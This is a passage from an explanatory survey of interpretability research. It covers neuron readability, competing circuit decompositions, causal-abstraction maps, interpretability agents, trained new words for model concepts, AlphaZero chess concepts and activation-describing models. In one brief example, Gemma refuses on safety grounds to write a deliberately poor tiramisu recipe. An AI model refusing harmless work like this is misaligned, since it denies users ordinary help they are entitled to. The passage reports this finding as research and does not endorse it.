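*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also by Shone and Dunlap, tests whether neurons chosen this way are useful. At spotting harmful text, the neurons beat searches for keywords or for similar passages, but classifiers that had learned from labelled examples usually did better still. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. That is a good result for parts that need no extra training, and it is easier to explain if the neurons do roughly what their descriptions say.

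### Deciding what counts as one job

A person or a language model still has to decide whether two concepts are "unrelated". The evangelist and the password tool are different things that share a name. The John neuron has one function if we describe it as producing the word "John", but two if we describe it as representing who or what the text is about. The J-lens is biased towards the first description because it gives its results as words.

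*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five tests researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or can't be split into smaller components. The tests aren't equivalent. On the two facts about John, the neuron fails the coherent-inputs test but seems to pass the causal-role test.

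People can also miss a connection because they lack the concept. A comment under the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder. The direction becomes more active when a system warms up, but also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic. This is a real possibility that helps Cammarata's case, but it also makes the case harder to refute, because a supporter can always say that an unexplained neuron responds to a single concept nobody has noticed yet.

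The best solution is to make predictions. Cammarata co-wrote the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which treats similarity of meaning as a secondary question. The researchers trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output, then group its firings into "modes" by the computation they take part in. In the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

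AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the description to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. This test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random texts. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which worsened the predictions of the model containing it, and then replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. Texts written with the help of the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions probably aren't just stories made up to fit a few examples, since they work this well on new text.

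### Weak activations and unusual texts

These results apply mainly to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its most extreme activations, roughly the highest 3% and the lowest 3%. Weaker activations are less specific. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and Trump's associates, and a *Titanic* neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. An auditor who counts these weak activations will find more neurons with several related roles. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

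Errors in the tools can also make neurons look less readable than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's firings seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata reasonably answers the worry about thresholds by arguing that the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron. But then the case depends on explanations of particular neurons, and the essay's headline figure adds little.

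The choice of texts matters too. Shone and Dunlap cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues showing that explanations of a neuron change with the dataset. testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire papers. testingthewaters also proposes that, at minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This is a fair demand, since people want to understand models partly to anticipate what they will do in unfamiliar situations.

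### Readable neurons and unreadable totals

A model made of readable neurons could still be too large to understand. When Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations they tested and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study of 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026) examined how many neurons other models need to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons on each token, though these were a smaller share of their total.

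| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew about twentyfold. Even with a perfect one-line description of every neuron, a full account of one token in the largest model would be 286,000 lines long. A question about one behaviour may need far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work at the research organisation Transluce with showing that small circuits of neurons can describe a model's behaviour accurately.

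Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small groups of neurons, called experts. The 7.8% also leaves out one expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues did not touch. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together required only 12%. These results concern how many neurons matter and don't test whether 90% of poles have one main job, which the group has promised to study separately.

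Other researchers were also cautious. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and Nanda said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

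Shone and Dunlap's result on facts suggests that combinations of neurons matter a good deal, because it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. A researcher who wants to know where the model stores a fact therefore needs to look at the group, even though each neuron may be readable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that for AlexNet, another early image classifier, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is an old design and that newer architectures made InceptionV1's neurons readable, but testing this would require repeating the comparison on a modern network.

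Neurons also make up only part of a transformer. Some of the parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found are in the attention heads. Othello-GPT represents the state of each square as a direction in the residual stream, not as the activation of a single neuron.

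## The case that many decompositions fit the same model

Researchers who test proposed algorithms, train dictionaries or study neurons disagree about where to look for a network's parts, but most expect one answer to be better than the rest. The SAE dictionaries that changed with size gave some reason to doubt this. Other researchers have since shown that rival decompositions of one network can all pass the field's standard tests. Perhaps one decomposition is correct and the tests are too weak to pick it out, or perhaps none is correct, in which case better tests would not help.

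### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough that they could list all its possible explanations. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 (an OR gate) and that they are not both 1 (a negated AND gate). Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and answer 1 if either holds.

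They started with the network and tested every circuit, meaning every subset of the neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Then they looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted together, and found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

One neuron can support more than one reading. If a neuron adds two binary inputs, its value is 0 when both are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. A researcher will call it an OR gate if they count any value above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if they set the threshold at 1.5.

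They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to test which groups of neurons in the network could represent the algorithms' intermediate gates. They found 159 assignments of neuron groups to gates with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which must use the same neurons for many tasks.

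The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily. Also, a circuit that works alone may not be what the whole network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network that copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is on. Either neuron alone gives the right output, so each passes as a circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between them and discards the true description, which includes both neurons. But if someone switches off A while the input is 1, the network still outputs 1, while the circuit with only A wrongly predicts 0. Switching off B rules out the circuit with only B in the same way.

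So a stricter test rules out some of the competing decompositions. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss because they had already passed the interchange interventions.

### Alternative groups of neurons in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some very different sets of connections must have almost the same total effect on the output.

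Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives in three small language models. The study started from a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, where removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", the riddle's intermediate step. Yavuz wrote 20 questions with this structure, kept those that each model could answer, and chose 12 neurons for each. Setting these neurons to the values they had on a simpler question, whose answer is the intermediate step, usually made the model prefer that answer.

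Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

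This looks more like redundancy than two rival explanations, since one decomposition could include both subsets. But it does show that "these neurons produce the answer" can be true of several groups at once. It is less clear whether the differences between circuits matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites research in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, which would make the choice between them fairly harmless. But its own experiments varied seven reasonable choices of analysis, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

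### How any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about alignment maps. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, as long as five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
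- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the map as a lookup table. In the birth-year example, one network goes directly from a book's title to the year without using the author. Someone who wants to find an author step in it can build a map that translates the activations for each book into a code made up of an author and a serial number.

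| Code | Where it occurs | Activations that the map assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| (Eliot, 1) | *Middlemarch* | The usual ones for this book |
| (Eliot, 2) | *Silas Marner* | The usual ones for this book |
| (Brontë, 3) | *Jane Eyre* | The usual ones for this book |
| (Brontë, 1) | Only after a swap | Any unused ones that give 1816 |
| (Brontë, 2) | Only after a swap | Any unused ones that give 1816 |
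| (Eliot, 3) | Only after a swap | Any unused ones that give 1819 |

To swap the author, the researcher translates the activations for *Middlemarch* into (Eliot, 1), changes "Eliot" to "Brontë" and translates back. No book has the code (Brontë, 1), so the person who builds the map can assign it activations that make the network answer 1816. All nine possible swaps then give the predicted year, even though the network has no author step.

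The conditions guarantee that this always works. The map can distinguish the inputs because each has its own activations. At least one set of activations leads to each output, so the builder always has activations to choose from. The serial number in the spare neuron preserves the rest of the information about the input.

The same map fits equally well if the algorithm counts the letters in the title instead of identifying the author. *Middlemarch* and *Silas Marner* both have 11 letters and *Jane Eyre* has 8, so this algorithm also gives the right year for all three.

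### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on a name-completion task. A typical prompt is "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to", and the right answer is "Anna". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The maps were reversible neural networks, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

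They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Even when the models' weights were random, the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every size. A model with random weights can't complete the names, so these results fall outside the theorem, which requires a network that solves the task. They are more worrying in practice, because they show that a map can compute the answer itself and then make the model output it.

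As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly both before and after that. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. A linear map came close only for the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the fully trained model had learned the variable and stored it as a direction, but they say they can't justify this formally.

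Flexible maps sometimes failed. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, maps at every layer matched the algorithm that compares each pair, but accuracy stayed near chance for the algorithm that stores only the first object's identity. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small to extract the identity. The name-completion maps also failed on test prompts with names that were not in their training data. A map that had found a real variable for name order should have worked for any names.

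### Attempts to rule out bad maps

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, as Geiger and colleagues did when they limited distributed alignment search to rotations. This restriction assumes that models store variables as directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that they knew of no variable in a pretrained language model that breaks this assumption. However, small recurrent networks do store some sequences nonlinearly.

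Even linear maps can go wrong, according to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*. Suppose a model has one number, $g$, that is $+1$ for "woman" and $-1$ for "man", and another, $n$, that makes the next verb plural if it is positive and singular if it is negative. The model never uses $g$ to choose the verb. A linear map can record the pair as $g$ and $n - g$. For a sentence about a man, with $n = -1$, these are $-1$ and $0$. Copying $g = +1$ from a sentence about a woman and translating back gives

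$$n = (n - g)_{\text{man}} + g_{\text{woman}} = 0 + 1 = 1,$$

so "is" becomes "are". The test suggests that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, but the map created the connection.

They found such a map for a real language model, Pythia-1B. Because that variable was implausible, they also tested a plausible one in Llama-3.1-8B, which was whether a sum such as 27 + 64 needs a carried 1. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. When they removed the two directions the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components may have made up for the loss, but the same method could also change answers by amounts other than 10, which have nothing to do with carrying. Rotations are safer in these experiments, though a version of the theorem in *Parasite Features* also applies to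 them under stricter conditions.

Some researchers would rather allow complex maps and penalize complexity, so that a complicated map is preferred only if it scores much better. This assumes that there is an agreed measure of complexity and that real variables are simple by that measure. Researchers who worked on probes tried several measures and never settled on one. Méloux and colleagues add that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and ask why one extra neuron should be enough to rule out a completely different explanation.

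The eight-layer maps scored equally well on the trained network and an untrained one, so comparing the two scores would have exposed the problem. But this test works only if the network uses whatever a map finds in the trained network alone. *Parasite Features* gives a reason to doubt that it does. Training probably creates the directions that change a verb or a sum, so a false connection between two directions could appear only in the trained network.

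A more demanding reply is that the algorithm must predict what the network does with new inputs. *Adam Bede*, another of Eliot's novels, has eight letters, so the letter-counting algorithm predicts that the network will answer 1816, while the author algorithm predicts 1819. This reply works only if researchers know which new inputs matter. New inputs of the same kind as before may not be enough, since the false connections in *Parasite Features* also worked on sentences and sums outside the map's training data.

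*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests the further restrictions of giving each variable its own separate group of neurons, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. It acknowledges that these restrictions together reduce the problem but do not remove it. For now, the most convincing case combines a simple map, a low score on an untrained network, success on inputs unlike those used to fit the map, and a drop in the model's performance when the mapped part is removed.

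### When two explanations are the same

Researchers need to know which explanations differ before counting them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if any network that could implement either one could also implement the other.

Nobody can examine every possible network, so they use an approximation. To compare two networks, they alter components that the first network doesn't need for the task, which should give a variant with the same interpretation. Then they check whether the first network's activations resemble its own variant's more than the second network's. They repeat this in both directions over $n$ rounds and count the number of times, $s$, that a network is closer to its own variant. The score is

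$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the networks share an interpretation, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

They tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related. On name completion, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with one another, Pythia models scored 0.92 with one another, and the two families scored 0.13 with each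 other, which agrees with earlier findings that they use different circuits.

This is useful because researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one. But it doesn't show which of several rival explanations of one network is right, because it doesn't identify the shared interpretation. To make the variants, researchers also have to know which components the network doesn't need, and the work on circuits suggests that there can be more than one answer.

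### Choosing a decomposition for a purpose

If many decompositions fit, researchers could stop looking for the true one and choose whichever is most useful. Williams and colleagues defend this view by comparison with biology. One scientist treats a nerve cell's firing as a single step in a larger mechanism, while another explains it by channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. Both describe real mechanisms, and the choice between them depends on what the scientist wants to know. Similarly, one decomposition of a network might be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. On this view, feature splitting in SAEs is no more of a problem than biologists studying both organs and cells.

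This is persuasive about how finely to divide a model. It's less persuasive about the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the level of detail fixed, so their explanations are rival accounts of the same thing at the same scale. A pragmatist could point out, as Méloux and colleagues do, that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is easier. However, two accounts of a network may agree only about the inputs that someone has tested.

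Geiger, Harding and Icard take a position between these. They connect the theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object runs almost any program. The usual answer was to require that the object's causes and effects match the program's. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the matching can be arbitrarily complex. Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements all those algorithms in their minimal sense, because each map lets someone control the network in that algorithm's terms, but they deny that every such match is explanatory.

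They argue that people usually want to know what the model will do with other inputs or after more training, not just to understand the behaviour they have already seen. An algorithm helps with this only if the network can handle new cases through the same variables, which is unlikely when the map between the algorithm and the network is foreign to how the network works. So a researcher who chooses a decomposition to predict new behaviour can choose badly, because its success depends on facts about the network.

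They also give a reason not to insist on a perfect fit. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly except for one pair, which it treats as matching when it doesn't. An algorithm that included this exception would fit perfectly, but the network's answer would no longer count as a mistake. The simpler algorithm without the exception explains the error, which makes it the better explanation even though it fits slightly worse. This supports the pragmatic view.

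Some networks may also divide more cleanly than others. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) split classifiers into smaller components and found that language models mostly kept their decisions on borderline inputs, while vision models often did not.

### Human explanations as the answer key

Without a single accepted decomposition, it is hard to evaluate interpretability research, and this matters more now that AI agents do some of it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on a circuit's components and describes what each one does. They tested it on six circuits that human researchers had already explained, and GPT-5 judged which published description each of the agent's answers matched. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler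 system that received a fixed set of results and answered in a single pass.

If several explanations fit a model, a published one is a poor standard for grading an agent, because the agent is marked down for finding a good alternative. The published explanation may also be incomplete. For example, human researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", and the agent disagreed. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label might still fit the name-completion prompts that the original researchers studied, but it describes the head's general behavior poorly.

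The agent can also get the right answer without doing the research. Claude could list the components of the best-known name-completion circuit, and their roles, from memory. To test how much this recall helped, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. The agent's performance fell sharply only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. This drop shows that the agent was using the evidence, but its success with less scrambling could reflect either memory or an ability to interpret noisy results.

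One proposed test for grouping attention heads needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. A good grouping puts interchangeable heads together and keeps the others apart, and the test scores this from −1 to 1. On five tasks, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The human explanations therefore capture something real, but not very much. The best automated grouping beat the published one on three of the five tasks, although the average automated grouping never did.

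This test does not use the human answer key, but it still assumes that attention heads are the right units. It could not count a part spread across several heads, such as the one Bushnaq and colleagues found, as correct.

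## Putting a model's concepts into words

Directions and neurons don't come with names, and existing words may not fit them because people made those words for their own purposes. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, therefore treat interpretability as communication between humans and models, which have different concepts. They recommend coining new words, as people already do when a useful idea has no name. "Doomscroll" is one example.

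Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment$_M$, with M for machine, so that nobody mistakes it for the human concept.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen once models outperform people. They cite move 37 in a 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised experts and which nobody has fully explained. Some people instead expect models to converge on human concepts as they improve. Another objection is that a long enough description in existing words would do. Hewitt and colleagues accept that it might, but they compare this to describing a house every time instead of saying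 "house". This concession implies that new words are convenient rather than necessary, which is a weaker claim than their title makes.

### Training a word while the model stays fixed

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word $w$ and train only its embedding, $E_w$. Each training example has a prompt $x$ that contains the word, a response $y_c$ that shows the intended concept, and a response $y_r$ that doesn't. Training looks for

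$$\min_{E_w}\ \text{average of } \mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model comes to prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it responds to prompts without the new word exactly as before.

Researchers tested a new word for "different from your earlier answers" on Gemma, Google's family of open models. When Gemma guesses a number from 1 to 9, it picks 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses have only about a 20% chance of including the right one. Ten random guesses have a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

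Whereas that word taught the model a human concept, another was meant to teach people one of the model's. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the best and worst became the training pairs for a word meaning "good" by Gemma's standards. When prompts asked for "extremely" good responses in this sense, the answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scoring, compared with 3.2 when prompts asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. But when the prompt asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often what it scored lowest. The word did reveal something about Gemma's standards, although it is easy to say in ordinary English that Gemma often gives refusals low scores.

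### What models said their new words meant

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) prompted a small Gemma model to explain words it had learned this way. One word stood for wrong answers. The training examples never described this meaning, but Gemma's output described such answers as showing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

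A model can make up a definition, so they checked each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word, which they call plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap that the definition closes between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples:

$$\frac{\text{with the definition} - \text{usual behaviour}}{\text{training examples} - \text{usual behaviour}}$$

The table gives the scores in per cent. A score above 100 means a stronger effect than in the training examples.

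| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

The long definitions did nearly as well as the words themselves, except for "like". But a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote these definitions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. Some of Gemma's text was also an example of the kind of answer the word describes, so Gemini's summary could have drawn on features of those examples, such as their short length, rather than on Gemma's description of them. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like".

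Some of the synonyms, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms, made little sense to people but still worked. For a new word that meant one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

Other synonyms may reflect the word an embedding started from more than the concept it was trained on. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". "Precise" still closed 48% of the gap for short answers, but asking for a precise answer would probably shorten it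 anyway. Passing the plug-in test therefore doesn't show that "precise" and the trained embedding mean the same thing to the model.

All seven concepts already had names. A further experiment used an unnamed concept, answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. When the prompt used a new word for this concept, 67% of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Training can therefore give a model a word for a concept that people would struggle to define, but the word alone doesn't help people understand the concept.

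### Chess ideas taught without words

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

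AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with weaker ones from the same position. They looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that was more strongly present along the preferred line at every move:

$$v\cdot z_t^{+} > v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every move } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line. For example, if AlphaZero chose a line because it made the pieces more active, a direction for piece activity would satisfy the inequality. Reversing the inequality extends the method to plans that avoid something. Among the directions that fit, the method favours those with few nonzero entries. The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late by using positions where two strong versions of the program chose different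 moves.

Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter kept concepts that AlphaZero could teach. A weaker, earlier version of the program studied positions that illustrated the concept, and the researchers tested whether it then chose the final version's moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter measured novelty by rebuilding each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in grandmasters' games:

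$$\text{novelty} = \text{error with human patterns} - \text{error with AlphaZero's patterns}$$

They kept a concept only if this was positive however many patterns they allowed, which removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, then tried to learn the concepts without being told what they were. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

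| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for results like these, so the gain is less certain than the reported error suggests, though still unlikely to be chance.

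It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have begun to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they trained another copy on unrelated positions to check for general improvement, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

One puzzle shows how hard these concepts are to name. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance left Black's king exposed enough for White to sacrifice its queen later. Each step has an ordinary chess description, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what this puzzle has in common with another from the same concept. They also note that any description in words "will inevitably resemble existing concepts",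 which makes it hard to judge from a description whether a concept is new. They taught by example because it was simplest and avoided errors that a written explanation might introduce. The experiment supports the idea that models can have useful concepts that experts lack, but the grandmasters made progress without new words for those concepts.

### Training a model to describe activations

World champions can study the moves of only a few models. Other researchers train one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary language. A labelled SAE latent also has a description, but a model trained this way can answer a question or describe a whole set of activations at once.

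*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, describes a system built to explain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compares the activations at each token with 32,768 learned directions and keeps only the 16 that match most strongly. The decoder, a copy of Llama with some extra trainable weights, receives those concepts and a question, but not the original activations. Because the encoder has no access to the question, it can't tailor its concepts to the answer.

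Training has two stages:

1. Llama reads 32 tokens of web text. The encoder processes its activations on the last 16 of them, and the decoder has to predict the next 16 tokens of the text. This trains both parts without any labels.
2. The encoder stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

With enough training, the decoder answered questions about age and gender, which it had not been trained on, about as well as a version that could read all the activations. A person can also check its answers against the 16 concepts. For example, Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder what Llama was considering besides numbers, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier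 work had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which is consistent with the decoder's description.

Huang and colleagues had less evidence about why Llama refuses harmful requests. Llama usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included "legal or formal contexts". They treat this as independent support for the decoder's explanation, but nearly all the requests were for help with crimes, so a legal concept could be active whatever the reason for the refusal.

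The concepts' interpretability began to level off after about 100 million tokens of data, and an ordinary SAE with 50 active latents overtook them.

*Activation Oracles*, by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), omits the list of concepts. The oracle is a language model whose prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations they want to ask about at those positions:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

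Here $h$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and $v$ is the activation from the model under study, rescaled to the same length. The oracle then answers a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". It trains on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about texts, and passages where it must predict the words before or after the activations.

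An oracle could answer many questions by reconstructing the original text from the activations and then reading that text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name, and asked it questions such as what the person's favourite food was. The oracle was right about 14% of the time on open models, up from about 5% without training, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. So it can extract some information that isn't in the prompt, but most of its answers were wrong. The facts may have been hard to find, since linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset. Users can't easily spot the wrong answers, because the oracle often guesses when it has little information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction among the problems that make oracles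 hard to evaluate.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the activations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that needs no questions. A "verbalizer" describes an activation in words, and a "reconstructor" tries to recover the activation from that description alone. After a first stage of training on example summaries, the two are trained together, and the verbalizer is rewarded for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions of the activation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve.

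Many details in the descriptions are nevertheless wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from Anthropic's four released systems into separate claims and had a language model check each one against the text that produced the activation. In another test, they gave a model only the description and asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

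| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Correct continuation chosen |
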